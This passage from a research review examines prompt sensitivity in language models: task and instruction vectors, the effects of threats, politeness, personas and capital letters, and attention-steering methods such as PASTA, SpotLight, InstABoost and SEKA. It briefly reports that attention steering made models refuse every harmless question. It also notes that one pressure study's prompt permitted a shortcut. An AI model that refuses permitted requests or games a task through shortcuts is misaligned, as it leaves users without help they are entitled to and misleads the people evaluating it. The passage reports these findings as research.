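Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the model's activity rather than from extra information. Heads chosen for instructions usually yielded a working vector from their activity on examples, but heads chosen for examples yielded less effective vectors from their activity on instructions.

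The two studies are compatible because they mostly concern different heads. Yang and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads and the top 20 function vector heads are largely separate sets. Their method selects heads only by whether their output is readable, while the function vector method selects them only by their effect on the answer.

Shuffling the examples may also cause the function vector score to miss lexical task heads. In "Greece: Beijing, China: Cairo", the pairs are wrong but the answers are still capital cities. A head that writes "cities" may already be active, so inserting its usual output would change little and the head would score low.

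The cut-offs also differ. Davidson and colleagues keep exactly 20 heads for each style, so a head that ranks 15th for examples and 25th for instructions doesn't count as shared. The 10% rule includes heads that name the task only occasionally. The 73% overlap and the four heads out of 20 therefore don't measure the same thing. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a common representation.

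Some task representations carry over between wordings even though they don't translate into meaningful words. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built vectors from the whole residual stream by subtracting its average on prompts without examples from its average on prompts with them. Nadaf tested these vectors on 12 tasks, with eight wordings of each, in six models. For the tasks that worked best in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, such as plurals and antonyms, using a vector with a different wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Yet the vectors translated into incoherent lists of words, even where they gave more than 90% accuracy.

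These figures are for the best layer and steering strength, so someone who had to choose both in advance would probably do worse. They still suggest that a search for heads with readable outputs will miss part of how a model represents a task.

### Instruction vectors

Function vectors come from the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed both the instruction and the question. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation that forms earlier. Their instruction vectors are the residual-stream states at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, before the question begins.

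The experiments used OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each one replaced the instruction with a filler token and patched the instruction vector from one or two layers into that token's position. This moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the state at the full stop contains a usable summary of the instruction.

Patching two layers together typically did more than the separate effects would suggest:

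effect(layers i and j) > effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

They measured the effect as the change in 1 / rank of the right answer. In a made-up example, patching layer 3 or layer 7 alone might raise this score by 0.05, while patching both raises it by 0.30. Patching one layer at a time would then underestimate each layer's contribution.

The researchers also wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction for some of the tasks. A linear probe on the instruction vectors identified the task with more than 98% accuracy. So these models usually still form a recognisable representation of the task when an instruction is reworded, and some failures may arise when later layers use that representation. But the probe only had to distinguish a few tasks, and it could have relied on words the rephrasings shared, such as "antonym".

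In the smaller models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths from the instruction's last token to the answer. Different tasks mostly used the same heads in early layers and different heads in later ones. They conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", meaning they determine which later heads process the question. This part of the evidence is weaker because they did not intervene on the model and followed only the one or two tokens that each head attended to most, which may often have been attention sinks.

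### A more general account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain sensitivity without reference to tasks or particular heads. They compare the model's internal states for two prompts with the same meaning, h₀ and h₁, at a given layer. If the states are close together, then approximately:

|change in log-probability of the answer| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to small changes in the state. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu argue that models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them, which allows the answers to differ.

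But the inequality only limits how much the answer can change, and a high limit doesn't mean it will change. The formula is also least reliable when the states are far apart, as they are in late layers. Part of the growing distance may come from longer vectors, since every layer adds to the residual stream.

The account does help to anticipate which kinds of change are risky. On open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then synonym substitutions. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. However, the account does not predict whether a particular wording will make the answer better or worse.

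### Forecasting which wording will fail

So far, lexical task heads have been used to explain failures after the fact. Yang and colleagues sorted prompts into successes and failures, then compared the heads' activity between the two groups. A forecast would use heads and a threshold chosen on some wordings to predict accuracy on other wordings.

A forecast from the heads would also have to beat simple rules, such as expecting higher accuracy from prompts with more examples. Even then, it would require running the model on each new prompt. If the answers to a set of questions are known, measuring accuracy directly would be easier, so the forecast would be most useful where the right answers are unknown.

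The repair method has a similar practical limit, because it needs the heads' average output from prompts that already work for the same task, and anyone who has such prompts could use one of them instead.

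## Capital letters, threats and expert personas in prompts

Popular advice on prompts is to put key words in capital letters, tell the model that a lot depends on its answer, or give it an expert role. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found expert roles recommended in Google, Anthropic and OpenAI documentation, with wording such as "You are a world-class Python developer". The usual explanation is that emphasis, high stakes or a role makes the model more attentive.

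This explanation contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the wording improves the answers, which anyone can check by comparing scores. The second is that attention causes the improvement, and testing that requires access to the model's internal activity. Even a measured rise in attention would not establish the second claim, because attention weight doesn't measure influence on the output.

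### Politeness, threats and tips

Researchers at the Wharton School tested several of these tips by repeatedly asking models the same questions, mainly from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question 100 times with each wording. Replacing "Please" with "I order you to" changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the gains and losses balanced out over the whole set.

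The test of threats and tips used five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from GPQA and from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question, which supplied 100 engineering questions. The researchers tried eight additions to the prompt, including a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars and threats to punch the model or kick a puppy. They ran each version 25 times per question. Most average effects were close to zero. Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark, 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. All but one of these 15 involved the two Gemini models.

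Two of the additions had larger effects on MMLU-Pro. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. A story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by almost 10 points. But that prompt also called the model an expert, offered it a billion dollars and said that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, so it's unclear which part helped.

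Meincke and colleagues also report that threats and tips raised accuracy on single questions by as much as 36 points and lowered it by as much as 35. With 25 trials, chance alone can produce such differences. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly under both prompts, two sets of 25 trials will differ by at least 36 points about 1.5% of the time, or on about three of 198 questions if all were this uncertain. The 60-point changes in the politeness test, which used 100 trials, are much too large for chance to explain. That test used a setting under which the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so if two answers are almost tied, a tiny change in their logits can reverse most of the responses.

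These models are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and o4-mini from April 2025. Prompting advice can also stop working when models change. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* says developers should expect to rewrite some prompts, because that model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested seven tones, with ten runs of each, on 570 questions from MMLU, an older benchmark covering 57 subjects. Dobariya and Kumar had earlier reported that GPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, but that test had 50 questions, so the difference was two questions. The table gives accuracy in the newer test for five of the tones.

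| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 60.5% |

Rude prompts no longer have an advantage in GPT-4o. Threats lowered accuracy in three of the four models, including by 11 points in GPT-5-nano. They raised it by 1.3 points, or seven to eight questions, in Gemini 2.5 Flash. That gain is statistically significant, but the test compares repeated runs on the same questions, so it shows that the gain would probably recur on those questions, not that it would appear on others. Some of the threatening prompts also contain insults, so the threats themselves may not have caused the drops in accuracy.

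Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a prompt's tone switches a model between modes of reasoning, and that polite wording makes attention more efficient. They describe the modes as speculative. They couldn't measure attention because the models are closed.

Other recent tests also found mostly small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from six benchmarks, each preceded by a sentence expressing one of six emotions. Accuracy usually changed little, though it varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger wording, such as "extremely angry" instead of "very angry", made only a modest difference. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* compared neutral, very friendly and very rude prompts in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. It found that rudeness significantly lowered accuracy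 only on some humanities tasks, and that it had fairly little effect on the Gemini model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network on questions with known answers to choose an emotion for each new question. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion for every question. The effect of wording on a single question may therefore be partly predictable, but the network uses only the question's text and nothing from inside the language model.

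### Expert personas

Basil and colleagues tested roles on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used GPQA and 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry, again with 25 trials per question. The roles were experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child and a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese.

No expert role reliably improved accuracy on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain there came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which raised its score by 9.8 points. On MMLU-Pro, five expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineer role adding 8.9 points, but no expert role significantly helped any of the other five models. Roles implying ignorance often lowered accuracy, and the toddler role did so in four of the six models, according to the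 online magazine Knowledge at Wharton.

The comparison may understate the value of a role, because the standard system prompt in these tests already told the model it was "a very intelligent assistant". Still, adding a specific expertise to this description gave no general benefit.

Roles can still change behaviour a great deal. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expertise unrelated to the question, it refused to answer in 10.56 of 25 trials on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. Roles also affect style. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found lower accuracy on MMLU with every version of the expert role. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, long expert descriptions raised the grades in five of eight categories, including writing and information extraction, but lowered the grade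 for coding. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) measures the depth of expert content separately from unsupported details and failures to follow instructions, because a single accuracy score can't capture such trade-offs.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) examines how a role affects a model's answer. The prompts told small models that they were a certain kind of student, such as a "good student" or a "bad student", and differed by only one word. The average effect was tiny. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probability of the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points lower for the negative descriptions than for the positive ones.

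They then selected questions the model answered correctly in one role and incorrectly in another, and copied activity from the successful run into the failed one. The largest effects came from the early MLPs and from attention in layers 9 to 11 of 16. Copying the first MLP's activity at the descriptive word alone worked almost as well as copying it at every position. This suggests that the early MLPs compute what the word implies about the role, and that attention in the middle layers carries this information to the answer.

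The attention heads read information about the role, but the experiment doesn't support the popular explanation that a better role makes the model attend more to the question. Poonia and Jain also didn't test expert roles, and their largest model had 3 billion parameters.

### Capital letters on a known answer

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim about capital letters more directly, by changing the letter case of benchmark questions without changing any words. In one version, the correct answer is in capitals and everything else is in lower case. In another, the answer has alternating capitals, as in "tArGeT". The paper tested nine language models, including two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

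They measured attention in the last layer, averaged over heads, just before the model produced its first token. They left out the system prompt and special tokens, which are often attention sinks. They then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 and added up the weights on the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. ARC consists of school science questions, and SQuAD tests whether the model can find answers in a passage. The SQuAD score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

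| Correct answer | MMLU-Pro attention | MMLU-Pro accuracy | ARC attention | ARC accuracy | SQuAD attention | SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text throughout | 3.7% | 39.1% | 6.1% | 88.0% | 2.9% | 62.6% |
| Capitals, rest in lower case | 5.0% | 41.7% | 8.2% | 88.9% | 5.6% | 64.8% |
| Alternating, rest in lower case | 5.9% | 32.6% | 10.4% | 87.2% | 4.7% | 62.2% |

On average over the three benchmarks, capitals raised attention to the answer by 2.05 percentage points and performance by 1.85, compared with normal text. Alternating case raised attention by 2.75 points but lowered performance by 2.6, so more attention to the correct answer can accompany worse results.

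The improvement on ARC is one question out of about 117, but some other models gained far more. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 29.6% to 44.4% on MMLU-Pro.

However, Dillitzer and colleagues capitalised the correct answer, which a user who doesn't know it can't do. Capitals make one option look different from the others, and a model that tends to choose the odd one out will score higher without reasoning any better. A good control would put a wrong option in capitals, but none of the study's 15 versions does this. People also tend to capitalise instructions, such as "DO NOT", but these experiments capitalised answers.

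Part of the rise in attention may come from how the model splits words into tokens. Qwen2.5 splits "unbelievably" into three tokens in lower case but six in capitals, and adding up attention weights over more tokens can give a larger total. In short sentences where changing the case didn't change the number of tokens, capitals raised attention by only 0.54 points and alternating case by 2.35. These figures are hard to compare with the benchmark results because the texts are shorter, but letter case still has some effect.

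Dillitzer and colleagues argue that alternating case lowers accuracy by drawing attention away from the rest of the text. One head in layer 24 gave the answer 18.9 points more attention. But alternating case also breaks words into unusual fragments, which could make them harder to interpret regardless of the attention weights. Changing the text can affect attention and accuracy separately, so the experiment can't show that one causes the other. Testing that would require changing the attention without changing the text.

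In a programming test from the same study, putting the target text in capitals raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 11.9% to 17.0% and slightly increased attention to that text. Putting the entire prompt in lower case gave the same 17.0% with almost no change in attention.

The study reports that the two reasoning models barely responded to letter case, and suggests that thinking filters it out. The evidence for this is poor. On ARC, where most questions have four options, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 6.8% and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.9%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Such low scores suggest that the test didn't capture these models' answers properly, which would also hide any effect on accuracy. The study measured attention before the first token of the response, so thinking had not begun and can't explain those measurements. Capitals also raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention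 to the answer on ARC from 0.6% to 0.9%, a small absolute increase but proportionally similar to the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

### When attention doesn't track behaviour

Two other studies from 2026 compared attention with behaviour in prompts unrelated to letter case. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a command-line tool that always returned an error. They inserted a message after the model had failed at least five times and its uncertainty had risen. They ran each of 50 tasks under six conditions (300 runs) and compared attention on the 36 tasks where all five messages had been triggered.

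One friendly message told the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop or try something else. Another contained the same words in random order. The others gave technical advice or similar but impersonal reassurance.

| Message | Share of attention to the message | Runs in which the model gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.25 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.30 | 12% |
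| Reassuring, first person | 0.43 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.47 | 14% |
| Reassuring words in random order | 0.55 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention but left the rate of giving up the same as with no message. Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention scores to how surprising the words are. Length is another possible cause, since the four readable messages, at 24, 30, 36 and 42 words, rank in the same order by length as by attention score. The comparison between the scrambled and friendly messages is the most reliable because both contain the same words. But it covers only one layer of one small model, and attention in other layers might match behaviour better.

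Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, studied repeated words in 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models classified 182 nouns, such as "tiger" and "bus", as living or nonliving. Each noun came up four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between, and the prompt included the earlier answers. Ren and Wang measured how far repetition increased the model's preference for the correct label:

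priming = log(p correct / p incorrect) at the fourth occurrence − the same quantity at the first

In all seven base models, which had no instruction tuning, priming was strong, and stronger for words whose earlier occurrences received more attention. In the instruction-tuned models, priming was weaker and sometimes negative, and its correlation with attention was below 0.12 in magnitude. Most of these models still gave the earlier occurrences more attention than they would have received if attention were spread evenly.

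Ablation supports a causal role for attention in the base models. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, removing the ten heads whose attention best predicted priming cut priming from 6.89 to 2.62, while removing ten random heads lowered it to 6.12. In the instruction-tuned version, removing the top ten heads changed it only from 2.05 to 1.97. But attention hardly predicted priming in the instruction-tuned models, so this ranking may have missed the heads that matter there.

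Copying probably explains much of the effect in base models. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, priming fell to about 15% of its original size, so the models had relied mainly on the answers, not the repeated nouns. A base model's attention to earlier text can be a useful clue to its behaviour on this task, but it is little help in understanding the instruction-tuned version, which most people use.

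### Which claims have support

Nobody has run a comparable test of attention for threats or tips. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of emotional or urgent wording. Santana and Vico cite an earlier study, EmotionPrompt, which reported measurements of attention and gradients for emotional prompts, but such measurements don't establish that attention causes any improvement. *Under Pressure* (2026) examined behaviour and internal activity in small models that received messages about deadlines or an audience during a programming task. Its "pressure" message also permitted a narrow shortcut, so a model that took the shortcut may have been responding to the permission rather than the pressure.

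| Popular claim | Effect on answers | Attention as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals make the model notice a word | Supported for marked correct answers in non-reasoning models, not tested for instructions | Attention rises, but no test of whether it causes the gain |
| More attention to the right text gives better answers | Refuted as a general rule by alternating case | Depends on the model and the text |
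| Threats and tips improve accuracy | Refuted as a general rule, and threats harm some models | No direct test |
| Politeness or rudeness improves accuracy | Refuted as a general rule, with large effects on some single questions | No direct test |
| Expert roles improve factual accuracy | Refuted as a general rule, though roles change style and refusals | Tested only for student roles in small models, where attention carries information about the role |

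The refutations apply to the models and benchmarks in these studies. A particular threat or role may still help a particular model, as the story about cancer treatment did. But someone would have to measure that gain on the task in question, and again when the model changes.

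## Raising a model's attention to an instruction from inside

Capital letters and other emphasis in a prompt change the text as well as the attention it receives. Someone with access to a model's internal activity can change the attention scores while the model runs and leave the text alone, which researchers call attention steering. This directly tests whether attention can be used to control behaviour. If it can, raising attention to an instruction should make the model follow it more often without making the rest of the answer worse.

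### Three ways to change the scores

Three methods rely on the fact that adding c to a token's score multiplies its softmax weight by e^c before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the formulas below, s is a token's score and p is the share of a head's attention that goes to the instruction before the change.

- Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which changes only selected heads. For every token outside the instruction, s′ = s + ln α, with α fixed at 0.01. This lowers the other tokens' weights a hundredfold relative to the instruction's.
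- Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced SpotLight, which works in every head. It sets a target share T. Wherever p is below T, s′ = s + ln(T / p) for the instruction tokens.
- Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, introduced InstABoost, which also works in every head but always adds the same constant. For the instruction tokens, s′ = s + B.

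If a method multiplies the instruction's weight by M relative to everything else, then:

new share = pM / (pM + 1 − p)

M is 1/α for PASTA, T/p for SpotLight and e^B for InstABoost. Suppose an instruction gets 10% of a head's attention and InstABoost uses B = ln 5, so M is 5. The instruction's share rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. The other tokens' combined share falls from 90% to 64%, but their relative proportions don't change.

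The methods differ most in how they treat heads that start with different shares:

| Instruction's share before | PASTA, α = 0.01 | SpotLight, T = 30% | InstABoost, B = ln 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 25% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

SpotLight makes its largest relative change in heads that hardly attend to the instruction, whereas InstABoost changes those heads very little. SpotLight leaves a head alone if the share of its attention on the instruction already meets a target, T. The heads it does change can still fall short of that target. Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that their new share is between T / (1 + T) and T, or between 23% and 30% for a target of 30%.

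### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues use a simplified model of reasoning called Logicbreaks to explain why such a boost should work. In this model, a prompt is a set of rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that fact". Some rules come from the instruction, and the rest come from the user's text and the model's output so far. For example, an instruction to answer in one sentence competes with a user's request for a detailed recipe. At each step, attention spreads equally over all the rules whose conditions hold, and the model adds up their conclusions.

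Let m be the number of instruction rules that apply and k the number of competing rules that apply. Without a boost, each rule has a weight of 1 / (m + k). With a boost:

weight of each instruction rule = e^B / (m e^B + k)

weight of each competing rule = 1 / (m e^B + k)

A competing rule that could just override the instruction before now has to be stronger by this factor:

(m e^B + k) / (m + k)

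With e^B = 5, the factor is 3 when there are five rules on each side, but only 1.4 when there is one instruction rule against nine others. According to the paper's introduction, a boost makes overriding the instruction exponentially harder, but this holds only when instruction rules make up a large share of the total. Since k grows by at least one with every step the model writes, the theory implies that the protection fades over a long answer.

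The second prediction is that too large a boost does harm. Competing rules include details that the answer needs, such as what the user asked, and the model stops using them if their weight falls below a threshold. The formulas link the two predictions closely, because a uniform boost weakens useful rules by the same factor as rules that would override the instruction.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that every rule that applies has exactly the same score before the boost, that every other rule scores much lower, and that facts are either true or false. It also doesn't account for heads with different roles. Guardieiro and colleagues tested it on a small model trained on logic problems, adding text to the problems to make the model break the rules. With a larger B, the text had to be repeated more times to cause two of the three kinds of failure they studied. Accuracy on normal problems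 fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5, a twelvefold boost.

This shows that the mathematics describes a model built for such rules. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models. Both predictions would be plausible there without any theory of rules, because softmax can only give the instruction more attention by reducing attention to other tokens.

### The comparison on Llama 3

Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two tasks concern refusals. In the other 13, the model has to answer as if it felt a given emotion (six tasks), answer as if it sought power or wealth (four), complete a sentence without toxic language (one), or answer factual questions (two). The table shows average success on each group of tasks. The last column shows the average fluency grade, from 0 to 2, that another language model gave on the 11 tasks without factual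 questions.

| Method | Emotions | Power and wealth | Non-toxic completion | Factual questions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 69.3% | 86.0% | 64% | 62.5% | 1.75 |
| PASTA | 82.3% | 88.5% | 58% | 56.0% | 1.75 |
| SpotLight | 92.7% | 79.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 1.51 |
| InstABoost | 88.0% | 92.5% | 62% | 62.5% | 1.72 |

InstABoost averages 83.5% over the 13 tasks, SpotLight 80.5%, PASTA 78.3% and the prompt alone 73.0%. InstABoost's advantage is that it never does much worse than the prompt alone. SpotLight did better on the anger task, where it produced an angry answer 100% of the time and InstABoost 78%, although each emotion task had only 50 prompts.

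The tuning favoured InstABoost over PASTA. For each task, the researchers used separate examples to choose InstABoost's multiplier, e^B, from a range of 1 to 20, while PASTA kept its hundredfold change and a fixed rule for choosing heads. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, so the tuning could almost switch InstABoost off where it didn't help. This may be why InstABoost exactly matches the prompt alone on factual questions. In a second model, Gemma 7B, the ranking also depended on the task. PASTA scored 58% and InstABoost 34% on open questions about power, but PASTA scored 34% and InstABoost 84% on open questions about wealth.

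### Following the instruction and forgetting the question

The researchers also graded relevance from 0 to 2, according to whether an answer engaged with the user's question. In one example, the instruction was to sound sad and the question was "How do you define art?" With a target of 20%, SpotLight produced a sad answer about art, which got a 2 for relevance. With a target of 40%, the answer was only about feeling sad while responding, and it got a 0. Guardieiro and colleagues call this failure over-focus. The main comparison allowed only targets below 40%, so this example illustrates excessive steering rather than SpotLight's performance when tuned.

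InstABoost kept a relevance grade of 2 on this question even with a multiplier of 19, while its fluency grade fell from 2 to 1. But the relevance grade doesn't measure whether an answer is right or complete. When a model instructed to be sad was asked to name the world's longest river, it answered the Nile both with the prompt alone and with PASTA. With InstABoost, its sample answer dwelt on tears and lost memories and had not named a river when it was cut off.

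PASTA can cause over-focus too. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-J had to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. Steering raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used PASTA to emphasise an instruction to refuse questions on harmful topics, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also refused every harmless question in the test. SpotLight largely avoided this with a target of 10%, but higher targets made models refuse more harmless questions.

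These failures limit control in practice. The theory predicts that over-focus will appear at some strength, but it doesn't predict the strength for a given prompt, so users have to find a safe setting by trial and error.

### Does it matter which heads one steers?

InstABoost uses no information about what any head does, yet on average it did better than a method that searches for the right heads. This is awkward for research on individual heads, because better control over instruction following did not require a theory of what they do. SpotLight gives a similar result. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. On average, the models followed every instruction in a prompt 43% of the time without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight.

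However, PASTA doesn't use such a theory either. It steers each head separately on about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranks the heads by the results, and keeps those that rank high on every task. For four tasks and 1,024 heads, this takes about four million test runs. The uniform methods did better than this search, but that doesn't show that they would do better than a selection based on a correct account of the heads' roles.

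Applying the same boost to every head also changes some heads much more than others. As the first table shows, a fivefold boost raises the instruction's share of attention by 26 percentage points in a head where that share starts at 10%, but by only 4 points where it starts at 1%. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that this makes it unnecessary to select heads, because heads that barely attend to the instruction barely change.

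The best evidence for steering only selected heads comes from the original PASTA experiments. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head of LLaMA-7B, performance on the JSON task fell below that of the unsteered model. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. The difference from InstABoost's results may come from steering strength. PASTA's hundredfold change, applied to every head, leaves very little attention for the rest of the prompt, while InstABoost uses a multiplier of at most 20. A fair comparison would tune the strength separately for selected heads and for all heads.

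Steering the selected heads also helped on tasks that were not used to find them. Over four tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3% without steering and 85.9% when the researchers chose the heads for each task using only the other three. Including the tested task in the search raised the average to 95.5%. Steering the heads chosen in LLaMA-7B also improved Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it raised the share of valid JSON by less than one percentage point and lowered the share of correct answers.

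Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering a single head, or all the heads in one layer, often made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse than it did without steering. This is evidence against very narrow interventions, but steering a well-chosen group of heads across several layers could still work.

### Editing keys in selected heads

A more recent method selects heads by a property that relates to their function. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, introduced SEKA, which changes the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any scores. In its simplest form:

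k′ = k + gPk

Here k is a token's key, g sets the strength, and P is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key along certain directions. The edit multiplies that part by 1 + g and leaves the rest unchanged. For a query q, this adds g(q · Pk) / √d to the token's score. Unlike InstABoost's constant, the added amount depends on the query and can be negative.

Li and colleagues found the directions by comparing a model's keys for the same words after different questions. For example, the sentence "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds" followed either a question about what the manager allocates or a question about a climate model. In some heads, mostly in middle and late layers, the key for "capital" differed considerably depending on whether the question made the word relevant. SEKA edits only the heads where this difference exceeds a threshold. The full method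 combines two sets of directions, one from relevant questions and one from irrelevant ones.

SEKA's main practical benefit over PASTA is speed. PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which efficient attention software avoids storing. On prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, SEKA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds, while PASTA raised it to 1.58 seconds.

SEKA also works well. One test gives the model an old fact and a new one, then measures how often it prefers the new one when answering a question. The table shows results on this test for two Qwen3 models, and results for the smaller model on a test of rewriting "he" and "she" as "they". For the last two rows, Li and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones.

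| Method | New fact, 4B model | New fact, 14B model | Pronouns, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emphasis | 45.0 | 37.6 | 90.5 |
| Asterisks around the text | 57.7 | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| PASTA | 97.2 | 76.8 | 94.6 |
| SEKA | 99.0 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
| Random directions, selected heads | 95.0 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Random directions, all heads | 86.1 | 95.3 | 37.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the drop to 37.0 that both the learned directions and the choice of heads are essential. On the pronoun test in the 4B model, the last two rows support their conclusion about the choice of heads. But on the new-fact test in the 14B model, random directions worked better in all heads than in the selected ones. Random directions also produced most of SEKA's gain on that test in both models, which means much of the effect doesn't depend on finding directions that represent relevance. The comparison still lacks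 a test of the learned directions in all heads.

### Where the extra attention comes from

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, used selected heads to control precisely which speaker a model described. The models were Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and SALMONN, which answer questions about sound recordings and are built on text models. Each recording contained six people speaking in turn, and a neutral prompt asked for a description of what one of them talked about. In 100 heads, Das added B to the attention scores of the chosen speaker's tokens and subtracted B from those of the other five. The models then described the chosen speaker in 90.7–99.0% of trials, compared with 6–16% without the edit.

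Das chose heads by the share of their attention to the recording that went to the speaker named in a question. Das also ranked heads on written passages, using the text models underlying the audio models (or, for Qwen2-Audio, a related text model), and then used the top 100 in the audio models. These heads steered the description correctly in 81–95% of trials, so a head's behaviour on text can help predict where to intervene when the same kind of model processes speech.

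The individual heads matter less than this suggests. A random two thirds of the selected 100 worked nearly as well as the full set. In Ultravox, ten random sets of 100 heads from outside the selected set, matched to it by layer, gave success rates from 0.7% to 66.3%. A study that tests only one random set could therefore greatly overstate or understate how much its choice of heads matters.

Das then measured where the chosen speaker's additional attention came from in Ultravox. At B = 2, 82% of it came from the other five speakers. But the edit reached its full effect only at about B = 5, and at that strength 17% came from the other speakers, 42% from the text of the prompt and 41% from the attention sink.

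Taking attention from a sink can activate a head that would otherwise write almost nothing. The edit may work partly by activating heads, not only by changing which speaker they read from. Das proposes testing this by changing only the sink's score, but did not run the experiment. That change couldn't explain the whole effect, because it carries no information about which speaker to describe, but it would show how much of the effect depends on the sink.

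Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the sink, 20% to the user's question and 10% to the instruction. If the sink is outside the boosted text, boosting the instruction fivefold changes these shares to 50%, 14% and 36%. Almost four fifths of the instruction's gain comes from the sink, so a better answer doesn't show that the model had been giving too much attention to the user's question.

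## Retrieval heads and long documents

When a user asks a question about a long document, the model has to find the relevant passage itself, because nobody has marked it in advance, as someone must do to boost an instruction. Researchers attribute much of this finding to a small group of heads called retrieval heads.

### Heads that copy from the context

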